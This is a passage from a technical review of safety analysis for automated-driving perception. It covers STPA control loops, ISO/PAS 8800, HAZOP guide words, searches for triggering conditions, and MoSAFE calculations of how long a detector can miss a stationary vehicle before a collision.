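The development loops added more to the analysis than the layer loops. They let the analysts find the incomplete reward function, which a diagram of the running car would not show because it comes from a decision made during development. Of the findings from the layer loops, the size of the scanning window is also a developer's decision, so it would appear in a development loop without any drawing of the layers. The other, the wrong value estimate, only restates the problem the analysts were trying to explain, that the network is wrong. Modeling the layers may help more with a detector. Qi and colleagues also applied DeepSTPA to a detector, on an underwater vehicle, but put that analysis on their project website,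 not in the paper.

### From a gap in the data to a missed trailer

*Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) gives a simple example of a development loop. The paper, from the Aerospace Corporation, a US space research organisation, analyses software that reads managers' weekly reports and picks out risks affecting several customers. One of the 13 control loops in the analysis is the tuning of the model. The developer is the controller, the tuning criteria are the control action and the training results are the feedback. The developer's process model is the false-positive rate the model has achieved so far.

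For a perception team, the last item is the most useful idea in this literature because it adds a second process model to the analysis, that of the developers. The car's process model may wrongly show the lane as empty, and some months earlier the developers may have wrongly believed that the detector was good enough. The following path, with invented numbers, connects these two errors.

1. The data team stops collecting at 100,000 images, each with one vehicle in it. Only 50 show a white trailer against a low sun. The team counts trailers and low-sun images separately, and both totals look healthy.
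2. Glare blurs the trailer's edges, and in 10 of the 50 images the annotators draw no box. A supervisor checks 1,000 images at random, which gives a chance of about one in ten of coming across any of the 10.
3. The developers set aside a fifth of the images for testing. The training set keeps 40 images of white trailers in low sun, and in 8 of them the label trains the network to report nothing.
4. In testing, the detector misses the trailer in all 10 of the images set aside. Two of these misses count as correct, because the labels have no box either. The other 8 join 100 unrelated misses, which makes 108 in 20,000, or 0.54 per cent. The limit is 1 per cent.
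5. The safety manager sees 0.54 per cent and approves the release.
6. A car drives towards a stationary white trailer with the sun low behind it. The detector's list is one entry short, the planner's lane is empty and the car does not brake.

In STPA's terms, the manager's approval is an unsafe control action because the manager releases the detector when it misses white trailers in low sun. In the loss scenario, the manager's process model contained only one average rate, and the feedback could not correct it because the test images came from the same pool as the training images. Nobody in the chain broke a rule. An analyst who included only the car in the control structure would have found only the short list.

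Analysts can break the path at several points once they have written it down. In Hawkins's example, people who took no part in development assemble a separate set of verification images. They add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. Experts might well include a white trailer in low sun, because people struggle with it too, but they would not include the grey hatchback at noon.

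A requirement for complete data is hard to meet. Hawkins lists six conditions for the sign detector: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, which gives 1,728 combinations, and he requires images of every viable one. His dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of less than one image of each kind per combination. Some combinations will not be viable, but he calls the list of conditions simplified, and the real list would be longer. He fills the gaps with synthetic images, some from generative AI, and has people check a random sample of those. Even images of every combination would not have prevented the collision with the trailer, because none of the six conditions is the colour of the object or its background.

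A gap can also come from another project. The developers in Hawkins's example save effort by starting from a network trained for an automated truck. If the truck's images contained few white trailers, the new detector may inherit that weakness, and its developers may not have access to the images that would reveal it. In this case, the missing feedback loop that Rismani and colleagues describe would be between two companies.

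### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers much of this path. According to its introduction, it tailors ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for the system's functional insufficiencies. It does not replace either of these older standards, so a perception team needs all three. By contrast, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study on software that estimates a battery's charge, left out ISO 21448 because the system had no complex sensors.

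The document proposes a causal model of errors that runs from root causes to effects on the vehicle. *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*, from UL Solutions, which sells training and consultancy on the standard, illustrates this with a training set that contains no examples of a certain animal. When the car meets that animal, the perception model misses it or takes it for something else, and the car may hit it. UL Solutions treats the animal's presence as the triggering condition and the gap in the training set as an insufficiency of specification. ISO 21448 already had those terms, but the newer document extends the causal chain back to the dataset and the decisions that shaped it.

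It requires a life cycle for every dataset, from gathering to maintenance. Hawkins reports that this must include safety analyses to identify weaknesses in the dataset, their root causes and their potential to violate a safety requirement. Each requirement on the data must be traceable to a safety requirement on the AI system. In the trailer example, someone would have to ask how a shortage of low-sun images could affect the car. The developers must also tell the vehicle's designers if the AI system meets its requirements in only part of its input space, so that the designers can restrict the function or add a sensor.

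For the period after release, the contents list includes field data collection, evaluation of field risk, and "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". This order makes sense for a network because training it on new trailer images can change its response to everything else. Abbaspour and colleagues note that insufficiencies found in operation are one recommended source of new safety requirements, which would bring findings from the road back to the data team.

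The loop works only if somebody notices the miss. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor that checks an AI component against formal rules, can switch the system to a safe state, and logs violations so that developers can improve the model or its specification. The paper presents the monitor as support for ISO/PAS 8800's call for continuous monitoring. But a list of detected objects that omits a trailer is still well formed, so a rule about the list alone would not catch the miss. The monitor needs something to compare the list with, such as radar data or earlier lists. If a stationary vehicle first appears in the list at 30 metres on a straight, open road, the detector must have missed it at 60.

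ISO/PAS 8800 gives no new way to decide which perception errors are dangerous, because it leaves hazard analysis and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. It does have an informative annex with an STPA example. In ISO's August 2024 draft, the example's headings are the four usual STPA steps followed by one on safety measures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component, which has not been done for Level 3 systems. ISO says that detailed requirements are not possible across so many uses of AI, and the document concentrates on how a project should argue that its own system is safe.

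### Beliefs with a stated uncertainty

In Hawkins's platform, the detector's results go into a database of objects that holds the system's "current belief about the state of the world", and each new frame confirms or revises that belief. A belief can have a strength as well as being true or false, and the detector's confidence scores already roughly indicate that strength. The proposal is to keep this information in the process model, so that it holds "there is a 10 per cent chance of a vehicle in the lane" instead of "the lane is empty".

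*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, a 2018 position paper by Krzysztof Czarnecki and Rick Salay, proposes that engineers define safety requirements for perception in terms of perceptual uncertainty. It identifies factors that influence this uncertainty when developers use supervised learning, including how well the development data cover driving situations, how reliable the labels are, and how much conditions on the road differ from the data. Most of the steps on the trailer's path would therefore raise the uncertainty, and a process model that recorded it would give the planner some warning.

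A planner can do more with the probability that a lane is occupied than with a bare "empty". Suppose it can only brake or drive on, braking prevents the collision, and a collision is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. If p is the probability of a vehicle in the lane, braking is the better choice when p × 100 is greater than 1 − p, which means the odds of a vehicle are greater than 1 to 100. The planner may therefore need to brake even when the lane is very probably clear.

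This only works if the stated probabilities are right. A detector is well calibrated if a vehicle is present in about 10 per cent of the cases where it gives a 10 per cent chance of one. It is overconfident if its stated probabilities are more extreme than its record justifies.

Suppose the car has a camera and a radar whose errors are independent, and that the chance of a vehicle was 50 per cent before either sensor's reading. The odds from the two sensors then multiply. The radar gives a 90 per cent chance of a vehicle, or odds of 9 to 1. The camera, dazzled by the sun, gives 10 per cent, or 1 to 9. The combined odds are even, so the car brakes. If the camera's software is overconfident and gives 0.1 per cent instead, its odds are 1 to 999 and the combined odds are about 1 to 111. That is below the planner's limit, so the car doesn't brake and hits the trailer.

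In both cases, the camera's most likely estimate was a clear lane, which was wrong. Whether the car braked depended only on how confident that estimate was, so an analysis should list an overconfident belief as a separate cause of an unsafe control action. Adding a second sensor, the remedy analysts try first, doesn't prevent this failure, because the second sensor was working and had detected the trailer.

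A tracker can be overconfident even when its detector is well calibrated. Suppose that each frame, taken alone, justifies odds of 2 to 1 that the lane is clear. A tracker that multiplies the odds from ten such frames, as if the frames were independent, gets 1,024 to 1. But if the same glare affected all ten, together they provide little more evidence than one frame, and the tracker's odds are far too high.

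The STPA handbook formally covers this as incorrect feedback or a misreading of correct feedback, but in practice analysts will ask about the confidence only if the diagram shows it as part of what the detector sends. The remedy is also different, because a team can correct overconfidence by recalibrating the scores or changing how the tracker combines frames, without finding any more trailers. Underconfidence should have an entry too, because a planner that never gets odds below 1 to 100 will keep braking on an empty road.

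Stated uncertainty does not cover missed detections, because if the detector proposes no box for the trailer, there is nothing to score. To cover misses, the software has to give the probability of an obstacle on each stretch of road, including those where it has found nothing.

The probabilities also come from data. In the invented test, the detector missed about half a per cent of vehicles overall, but every white trailer in low sun. A system that assigned a half per cent chance of a miss to every vehicle would be well calibrated on average but wrong about those trailers. The shortage of images that caused the misses also kept them from showing up in the calibration, so the uncertainty estimates are least reliable where they are most needed. This also limits any scheme that rejects uncertain detections, because it cannot catch errors the detector makes with high confidence.

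## Listing perception errors and the conditions that trigger them

To measure how often a detector errs and how far its confidence scores can be trusted, a team needs to know which errors to look for and in which conditions. There are only a few kinds of error to list, but the conditions that can trigger them are open-ended.

### Guide words for a detector's output

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a technique that suits the listing of perception errors. A team applies a fixed set of guide words to each flow in a plant, such as coolant in a pipe. "No", "more" and "reverse" prompt the team to consider what happens if there is no coolant, too much coolant, or coolant running backwards. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the guide words to perception. They see merit in STPA for a whole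 vehicle but prefer a flow-based method for perception because its job is to process information.

They started with the 11 standard guide words, added "intermittent", and dropped "before" and "after" because what is in the car's model of the world matters, but not the order in which it got there. The table lists the resulting ten, applied here to a stationary vehicle ahead.

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
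|---|---|---|
| No | A relevant object is missing from the output | The list omits the vehicle |
| Part of | Something in the scene is missing from the output | The list has the lorry's cab but not its trailer |
| Less | Several objects are missing | The list has one car from a queue of four |
| As well as | The output includes an object that is not there | The list has a second vehicle beside the real one |
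| More | The output includes several such objects | Reflections in a glass building add three vehicles |
| Other than | The class is wrong | The vehicle appears as a road sign |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | The vehicle is left of the lane's centre but appears to the right |
| Early | The object appears sooner than necessary | The car brakes for a vehicle that is still very far away |
| Late | The object appears too late for a safe response | The vehicle first appears at 30 metres |
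| Intermittent | The object comes and goes, or its class changes | The vehicle appears in every other frame |

Some entries overlap, and Molloy and McDermid accept that further experience might reduce several of them to false positives and false negatives. There is no separate guide word for a misplaced object. Their worked tables cover this error by applying "more" and "less" to a quantity such as distance, so "more" can mean either extra objects or a larger value. A team therefore has to decide which quantity it is examining before it applies the word.

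Their examples come from real systems. One Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, and another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. The first error was probably harmless because the truck would vanish as the car drove on, but the second could make a car slow down when the driver behind doesn't expect it. They use the changing labels in the Tempe collision as an example of "intermittent". They also use that collision to illustrate "late", stating that the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, although according to the accident report, it classified her as a "bicycle" at that moment.

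Molloy and McDermid call a dangerous mismatch between the car's model of the world and reality a "hazardous internal system state". Some mismatch is always present, because sensors have finite resolution and software takes time to run. The team uses the guide words to list possible mismatches, then has to judge which of them are dangerous.

### A partial analysis of a lane-keeping car

Molloy and McDermid demonstrated the method on parts of an automated lane-keeping system, which steers a car within its lane and controls its speed. They divided the system into services, such as lane centring and adaptive cruise control, and then identified the quantities each service needs. Their table has a row for each combination of quantity and guide word, which gives the deviation, the hazard, the consequences on three types of road, and possible causes.

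Lane centring by camera depends on six perceived quantities, including the drivable area, the lane markings and the curvature of the lane. Applying the guide word "as well as" to the drivable area showed that the car might drive onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, or into a bus lane or onto the pavement in town. "Intermittent" detection of the lane markings could lead to erratic driving and a collision.

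The rows relevant to a stationary vehicle concern distance. In the cruise-control table, a radar that overstates the distance brings the car too close to the vehicle ahead. But in the emergency-braking table, an overstated distance makes the car brake too early, which frustrates the driver, while an understated distance makes it brake too late and perhaps collide. These two consequences appear to have been swapped, since software that overestimates the gap will brake late. Such slips are easy to make in a long table of similar rows, so someone other than the analyst still has to check the entries that the guide words prompt.

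The causes are also rather general. "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" appears in every row for lane centring and would cover any error of a learned network. The closest entry to a triggering condition is that environmental factors obscure the lane markings. The analysis therefore lists the errors well but doesn't explain when they happen.

Listing perception errors can lead to useful requirements. For example, a forward-facing radar cannot detect a vehicle at a negative distance, so the software should reject negative distances. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that contributed to two deaths partly because it failed to respond to impossible values. They also derive cross-checks between sensors and suggest that requirements could cover the choice of training data.

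The paper answers the objection that competent designers would find these problems anyway by noting that similar malfunctions have reached cars on the road. This is a good reason to want a systematic method, but it doesn't show that this method would have caught them. The analysis examines one sensor at a time and leaves failures that affect several sensors to later work. Trials of the method had only begun, on a small delivery robot.

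Guide words can also help analysts find triggering conditions if applied earlier in the perception process. *The missing link* (2021) describes CV-HAZOP, in which analysts model the whole computer-vision process and then use guide words to find ways of disturbing it. If the model includes the light that reaches the camera, for example, "more" suggests glare. The analysts then keep the results that are relevant to the task and the operational design domain. The method is systematic, but it can be exhaustive only for what the model includes, and a model of the camera and its surroundings would not include the peculiarities a particular network acquired in training.

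### Four ways to find triggering conditions

Published work offers several other ways to build the list of conditions. The table compares four of them.

| Approach | Starting material | Source of new conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA loss scenarios | A hazard and a control structure | Analysts, prompted by each scenario | Conditions linked to commands and hazards |
| The methods listed under Clause 7 of ISO 21448 | Known weaknesses, or the operating environment | Analysts and the standard's list of factors | A list of insufficiencies and triggering conditions |
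| An ontology of road scenes | A list of potential conditions | Existing lists, expressed in a formal vocabulary | Test cases, and thresholds at which a condition matters |
| A Bayesian network | Labelled detector results and experts' first guesses | Experts examining scenes that the network explains badly | Conditions with an estimated effect on the miss rate |

### From loss scenarios to low sun

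In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tested whether STPA can supply the triggering conditions that SOTIF needs. As an example, they considered two hazardous behaviours that bring a self-driving car too close to a pedestrian: not braking to a standstill for a pedestrian in its lane, and steering out of its lane towards one nearby.

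Their control structure separates sensors, controllers, actuators and the physical process, and includes a remote human operator. They derived 14 unsafe control actions from this diagram and set aside two that involved the operator's own mistakes. The remaining 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. Many of these differed only in which part of the control loop went wrong, or in whether the pedestrian was already in the lane or had just stepped into it. The team removed 48 scenarios, mainly faults in control units and communication networks, because they belong to functional safety, which left 55 for SOTIF.

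The team then added a fifth step to STPA to look for triggering conditions for each remaining scenario. In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a person because its perception system supplies false information. They named low sun as a possible triggering condition and linked it to the scenario through a functional insufficiency, recording that low sun can dazzle the sensors and that the perception system may not be robust enough to cope.

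The final list has 18 triggering conditions. Some were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible conditions. The list was deliberately limited to the main types. For example, four entries cover rain, wet roads, dirty roads and a dirty vehicle, where ISO 21448 makes much finer distinctions.

Graubohm and colleagues reject an earlier criticism that STPA leads to random brainstorming, and they have a point, because each scenario gives the analysts a particular fault in the control structure to explain. But they deliberately kept environmental causes out of the loss scenarios, so a scenario ends with "false information from the perception system". The analysts listed low sun because they already knew that it dazzles cameras, and they would list a white trailer only if one of them thought of it.

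The team also found STPA's instructions for the last step too vague to lead reliably to triggering conditions. Two software tools for STPA could not record the links between scenarios and conditions, so the team built its own tables. It had no use for the handbook's distinction between a flawed control algorithm and a flawed process model, because the possible causes were the same for both. Thus the idea of a false belief did little here to explain why a detection was missed, although it is very useful for explaining how a missed detection leads to a missing brake command.

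Graubohm and colleagues were most concerned that an analysis team might overlook a hazardous behaviour. If the team misses a way the car could endanger a pedestrian, it will also miss the commands, scenarios and conditions that follow from that behaviour. The researchers leave open how to check that an analysis was thorough enough.

### Working from existing lists

ISO presents STPA as one of many ways to carry out Clause 7. According to Graubohm and colleagues, analysts following the clause can either look for scenarios in which known weaknesses cause hazards or go through the conditions in which the car will operate. An annex lists factors to consider, including types of bad weather such as rain, sleet, snowfall, lying snow, hail and fog.

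A team can work forwards from a list of triggering conditions. For example, it might start with fog, note that fog reduces the contrast of the camera image, infer that the detector may omit the stationary vehicle, and conclude that the car may not brake. This can reveal hazardous behaviour that nobody had considered. But Graubohm and colleagues conclude that this method hardly helps to find new triggering conditions, because it starts from those already listed.

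Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied several of the standard's methods to a trajectory planner for German motorways. The planner chooses the car's path by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. Conrad and Schildbach used the resulting structured list of insufficiencies and triggering conditions to revise the planner's design. The standard's general instructions are therefore specific enough for a team to apply to one component.

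The planner's designers assumed that it receives a complete list of surrounding objects every 50 milliseconds, with reliable predictions for the next six seconds. A missed trailer violates that assumption, so whoever supplies the list has to deal with it. This division of work is reasonable as long as the perception team knows about these assumptions.

Analysts can also put the wrong things on these lists. Conrad and Schildbach note that some of the triggering conditions proposed in a published study of lane keeping did not seem to fit ISO's definition. Graubohm and colleagues found a similar problem in ISO's own STPA example, which lists "causal factors" without distinguishing conditions outside the car from weaknesses inside it. If a team records "poor detection of white objects" as a triggering condition, nobody can look up how often it occurs on the road.

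An ontology can prevent some of this confusion. It is a formal vocabulary that defines the kinds of things a scene can contain and how they relate, such as a vehicle that stands in a lane and has a colour. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes a project that began with an extensive list of potential triggering conditions from standards and other published work. The researchers expressed these conditions in an existing scenario ontology and gave them parameters so that software could build them into test cases.

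The researchers then compare the function's performance with and without each condition. A condition that changes performance is confirmed as a triggering condition rather than a "potential" one, and the tests show the level at which it begins to matter. For the white trailer, a team might lower the simulated sun one degree at a time and record when the detector starts to miss the trailer. The team could also test combinations that no list contains, such as a white trailer under a low sun, which might be listed only as separate entries. The results of a simulated test depend on how faithfully the simulator reproduces glare, and the approach can vary only what the ontology describes. The researchers left two tasks for later: defining conditions that existing standards give no way to parametrise, and finding a method that captures most of the conditions arising from weaknesses in perception.

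### A statistical search for unexplained misses

Experts can learn from a detector's results that their list of triggering conditions is incomplete. Adee, Gansch and colleagues used a Bayesian network to do this in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023, first presented in 2021). A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Unlike a neural network, it is small enough for a person to read.

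The data came from four lidars on the roof of a test car, which drove mostly on European motorways. A neural network detected vehicles in the recordings, and the dataset contained about 20,000 labelled instances. The method has six steps:

1. Experts name the conditions that they expect to cause missed detections and draw an arrow from each to "missed". Their first guesses might include occlusion, where something hides part of the vehicle, and reflection.
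2. Software fills in the tables by counting. If a combination of conditions u occurs M(u) times in the training data, and the detector misses the vehicle in M(u, missed) of these cases, the estimated probability of a miss is M(u, missed) / M(u).
3. For each vehicle in separate test data, the software looks up the probability of what actually happened. It then calculates a p-value, the share of outcomes in the training data that were at least as improbable.
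4. The software counts the outcomes in each scene whose p-value is below a threshold α, such as 0.05. If they make up more than a share α of the scene, the scene is "relevant".
5. Experts look at the relevant scenes. They either name a new condition or class the scene as an "acceptable random occurrence".
6. The team adds the new condition to the network, learns the tables again and repeats the test. If the score for relevant scenes falls, this supports the new condition, but the experts make the final decision.

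As a simple example of the fourth step, suppose the network gives every vehicle the same probability m of being missed. With the paper's rule for handling ties and a large training set, a scene is then relevant whenever the detector misses more than a share m of its vehicles, whatever the value of α. If the detector misses one vehicle in 200 and a typical scene contains ten vehicles, a single miss makes the scene relevant. The experts therefore receive nearly every unexplained miss. They can see where their explanation falls short, but they still have to find a better one.

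In one of the paper's example scenes, several cars stand on a trailer and some of the ground-truth labels are wrong, so an apparent miss can come from an annotator's mistake. If the test data do not support one of the experts' original guesses about which conditions matter, Adee and colleagues allow for removing it.

The main result is in Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), which added traffic density to the network as a new triggering condition. An engineer might well have guessed this, because vehicles in dense traffic hide one another. The method is useful because it tests such a guess against data and measures how much density matters when occlusion is already in the network.

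To test a condition, the team also needs labels for it. To add "white trailer", someone would have to record the colour of every trailer in the dataset, and there might be too few to fill in a table. Adee lists rare events and the availability of labelled data among the limitations of the approach.

### Starting from the known limitations of neural networks

A team can also start from the known limitations of neural networks. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) takes five such limitations from earlier research and assesses each for a camera-based perception system in a car with Level 3 automation or higher. It combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262, which rates severity, exposure and controllability, with a procedure from the automotive cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, which rates threats by their impact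 and by how feasible an attack is.

| Limitation | Resulting hazard | Security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalisation | The network misses objects in conditions unlike its training data | High |
| Lack of efficiency | Perception is too slow for the car to brake or steer in time | Low to medium |
| Lack of explainability | Developers cannot find or trace hidden faults | Medium |
| Lack of plausibility | Impossible outputs, such as floating pedestrians, cause wrong manoeuvres | Medium |
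| Lack of robustness | Small or deliberate changes to the input cause wrong classifications | High |

The combined approach of Pavlitska and colleagues covers attacks that a SOTIF analysis would exclude. In one of their threat scenarios, an attacker puts a specially designed sticker on a vehicle, and the network classifies the vehicle as empty road. As with the white trailer, the vehicle is then missing from the approaching car's list of detected objects. They rate the potential impact as high and the feasibility as medium, because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle.

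The five limitations are a useful prompt for a team that would otherwise think only about weather, but they are too broad to serve as triggering conditions. "Unseen conditions" covers both an overturned lorry and an unusual shade of paint, so a team can't tell from it which to test. Lack of explainability makes the other errors harder to find, but it is not itself a perception error, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe it as not directly hazardous.

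The choice of procedure is also debatable, because ISO 26262's hazard analysis is for malfunctions, and a network that fails on an unfamiliar object may not have malfunctioned. Pavlitska and colleagues state that the ratings are their own judgement, made without incident data or a panel of experts. The ratings can help a team decide what to investigate first, but they are not evidence of how often any of these errors happens.

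### Errors that fit no human category

All of these approaches require a person to name a condition at some point. Analysts think of low sun because it bothers human drivers, and an ontology contains things that people have words for. But a network may rely on image features that no analyst would name, such as a texture that happened to accompany vehicles in the training data. If its errors depend on those features, even a carefully compiled list of human concepts will miss them.

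Pavlitska and colleagues describe attacks in which small, deliberate changes to an image cause an error. They note that this weakness may be inherent in how networks separate classes, so better training data may not remove it. Molloy and McDermid point out that perception systems are better than people in some respects and worse in others, which makes their mistakes hard for drivers to predict. The error with the grey hatchback at noon may be of this kind. In the procedure of Adee and colleagues, experts who looked at that scene and noticed nothing unusual would classify the error as an acceptable random occurrence, although "random" here means only that they could not name a cause. Adee lists the difficulty of telling randomness from lack of knowledge as a theoretical limit of the method.

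The objection gives reason to doubt that all the triggering conditions can be listed in advance. It does not affect the list of errors, because a missing or misplaced object is on that list whatever feature the network responded to.

The best reply is to find the errors first and name the conditions afterwards. A team tests the detector on many images, searches the results for clusters of errors, and then describes the clusters. Machine-learning researchers call this slice discovery. A neural network converts each image into a long list of numbers before it produces its output, and images it processes similarly tend to have similar numbers. Software can group the test images by these numbers and look for groups with unusually many misses.

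In the invented test, the developers recorded 108 misses in 20,000 images, including 8 in the 10 images of a white trailer in low sun. If the software grouped those 10 images together, the group's miss rate would be 80 per cent, and an engineer looking through the images would soon notice the trailers, even if nobody had thought of white trailers beforehand.

A high miss rate in a small group can also be due to chance. Suppose the software divided the 20,000 images into 1,000 groups of 20, and the 108 misses were scattered at random. About five groups would still contain two or more misses, a miss rate of at least 10 per cent. An engineer looking at one of these groups could probably find something the images had in common, such as wet asphalt or a fence. The team therefore has to collect new images that fit the description and test the detector on them. If the miss rate is high again, the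 team has found a triggering condition. If it is normal, either the cluster was a coincidence or the description did not capture what the images had in common.

Sometimes a cluster is real but nobody can describe it. Such a cluster does not fit ISO's definition of a triggering condition, and the team cannot write an exclusion for it in the operational design domain. The team can still run the detector on recorded drives and count how often an image falls into the cluster. The car's software can also check images against the cluster while driving and slow the car when one matches. Both uses work only while the developers keep the same network, because retraining changes the numbers that define the cluster.

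The search also covers only the images that the team has collected and labelled correctly. If the test set had contained no white trailers in low sun, the search would not have found that cluster. The two trailers that the annotators overlooked counted as correct, and regrouping the images would not have changed that. An ordinary test set will not include a vehicle with an attacker's sticker, so the team has to create such images deliberately. A single miss, such as the grey hatchback, does not form a cluster.

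## When missed detections add up to a collision

The detector missed the grey hatchback for two seconds. Whether a gap that long leads to a collision depends on when it occurs during the approach, so engineers have to specify how long or how often the detector can miss the vehicle before the error becomes dangerous.

ISO 21448 takes some account of time. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), an example in one of the standard's annexes sets an acceptance criterion for late or missed detection, measured in collisions per distance. The hazardous behaviour there is failing to detect an object until a crash is unavoidable. Because this defines the error by its result, a perception engineer with a recording of hits and misses still has to work out at which frame the crash became unavoidable.

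### From single errors to patterns

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's STEAM (SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model) adds a time dimension to ISO's chain from triggering condition to harm. An error sequence is a series of errors over successive frames, and it is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern specifies how large, how long or how frequent the errors must be to cause such behaviour.

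A single pattern can cover many sequences of errors. For example, "the detector misses the vehicle for at least two seconds in total" covers both a single two-second gap and twenty gaps of a tenth of a second each. STEAM has a matching term for the car's own behaviour, the hazardous behaviour pattern, such as "the car fails to brake for at least two seconds in total when it should be braking".

The idea goes back to *The missing link*, which pairs a pattern of misperceptions with the driving scenarios where it is dangerous. Its example is a car that turns across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The scenario is essential because a run of misses that is fatal behind a stationary vehicle may be harmless behind one that is pulling away. STEAM extends the idea from perception to prediction and planning.

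### Fifteen seconds of gentle braking

MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) is Czarnecki and Kuwajima's method for finding these patterns. In their main example, a car travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should stop 5 metres short of that vehicle. The planner continually calculates the braking it needs:

required braking = v² / (2 × (d − 5))

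Here v is the car's speed in metres per second and d is the distance to the other vehicle in metres. At the start this gives 15² / (2 × 112.5), or 1 metre per second squared, which is gentle braking. If nothing goes wrong, the car brakes at that rate for 15 seconds and stops where it should.

If the required braking rises, the planner brakes harder, up to the car's maximum of 8 metres per second squared. If it falls below 1 metre per second squared, the planner accelerates at 1 metre per second squared until the car is back at 15 metres per second. So if the planner's list is empty because a vehicle was missed, the car stops braking and speeds up towards that vehicle.

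Suppose the detector processes ten frames a second and misses the vehicle in the first frame. The car travels 1.5 metres without braking, and the required braking rises from 1 to 1.014 metres per second squared, a change no passenger would notice.

Longer gaps use up the margin. In one of Czarnecki and Kuwajima's examples, braking stops for 1.9 seconds when the car has slowed to about 12.4 metres per second. After this gap, the required braking has doubled to 2 metres per second squared, which is still moderate. About two seconds later, braking stops again for 2.1 seconds. Even full braking is then too late to prevent a collision, and the car hits the other vehicle at 6 metres per second.

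Those two gaps add up to 4 seconds, but a single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to the same impact speed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, whose proof they omit, that one gap can always replace several and produce a harder impact. An engineer who knows only the total time without braking can therefore calculate the hardest possible impact.

### The shortest dangerous gap

The shortest interruption that can end in contact lasts 1.97 seconds. The derivation is short enough to reconstruct. Let v be the car's speed when the gap begins, and τ the length of the gap in seconds. Up to that moment the car has braked as planned, so the other vehicle is v²/2 + 5 metres away. During the gap the car travels vτ + τ²/2 metres and reaches a speed of v + τ. It then needs (v + τ)²/16 metres to stop at full braking. It just touches the other vehicle if

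vτ + τ²/2 + (v + τ)²/16 = v²/2 + 5

The smallest τ that satisfies this equation occurs when v = 9τ/7, which gives τ² = 35/9 and τ ≈ 1.97.

At that point v is about 2.5 metres per second, and the other vehicle is 8.2 metres away. The shortest dangerous gap in detection comes at the end of the approach, when the car is barely moving and might seem out of danger. At the start, the car could continue at a constant 15 metres per second for about 6.9 seconds, or nearly 70 missed frames in a row, and still stop in time at full braking. Near the end, 20 misses in a row would cause a collision.

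Gaps longer than 1.97 seconds can cause harder impacts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify these impacts by ISO 26262 severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (up to fatal injuries).

| Worst possible severity | Impact speed (metres per second) | Total time without braking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | – | Under 1.97 |
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
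| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

Only 1.6 seconds separate a gap that can't cause a collision from one that might kill someone. The difference may be even smaller. The same equations of motion reproduce the first three limits in the published table, but for an impact at 10.3 metres per second they give about 3.37 seconds instead of 3.57. If 3.37 is right, the S3 band starts two frames earlier than the table shows.

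The classes describe injuries to people wearing seat belts in the front of the moving car. Czarnecki and Kuwajima cautiously assume that this car loses all of its impact speed in the collision, although it would lose only about half if it hit a vehicle of equal mass. The estimate leaves out anyone in the stationary vehicle or standing behind it to open the boot.

### Working back to the detector

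A perception team cannot directly use a limit on lost braking, because its software does not brake. MoSAFE turns that limit into one on missed frames by working backwards through the software, one component at a time. At each component, the analyst looks for the broadest set of inputs that would produce the unwanted output. This set is called the weakest precondition, a term from the mathematics of proving programs correct.

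1. At the brakes, a collision requires at least 1.97 seconds without braking. With ten time steps a second, this rounds down to 19 steps. The planned approach lasts 15 seconds, or 150 steps, and any lost braking makes it shorter. The hazardous behaviour pattern is therefore 19 or more lost steps out of 150.
2. The planner loses a step of braking whenever the tracker's output omits the vehicle, and in this model for no other reason. The pattern at the tracker's output is the same, 19 or more omissions in 150 steps.
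3. The tracker keeps a vehicle in its output through a short run of missed frames. It can hide the detector's misses from the planner, but it never adds any. For the tracker to omit the vehicle 19 times, the detector must have missed it at least 19 times.

So if the detector misses the vehicle in fewer than 19 of the 150 frames, its misses can't cause a collision in this scenario.

Many sequences with 19 or more misses are harmless, however. Suppose the tracker bridges runs of up to nine missed frames, as the one in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's test vehicle does. A detector that misses the vehicle in every other frame produces 75 misses, about four times the limit, but the tracker bridges them all. A run of 50 misses at the start also exceeds the limit, but leaves plenty of time to stop.

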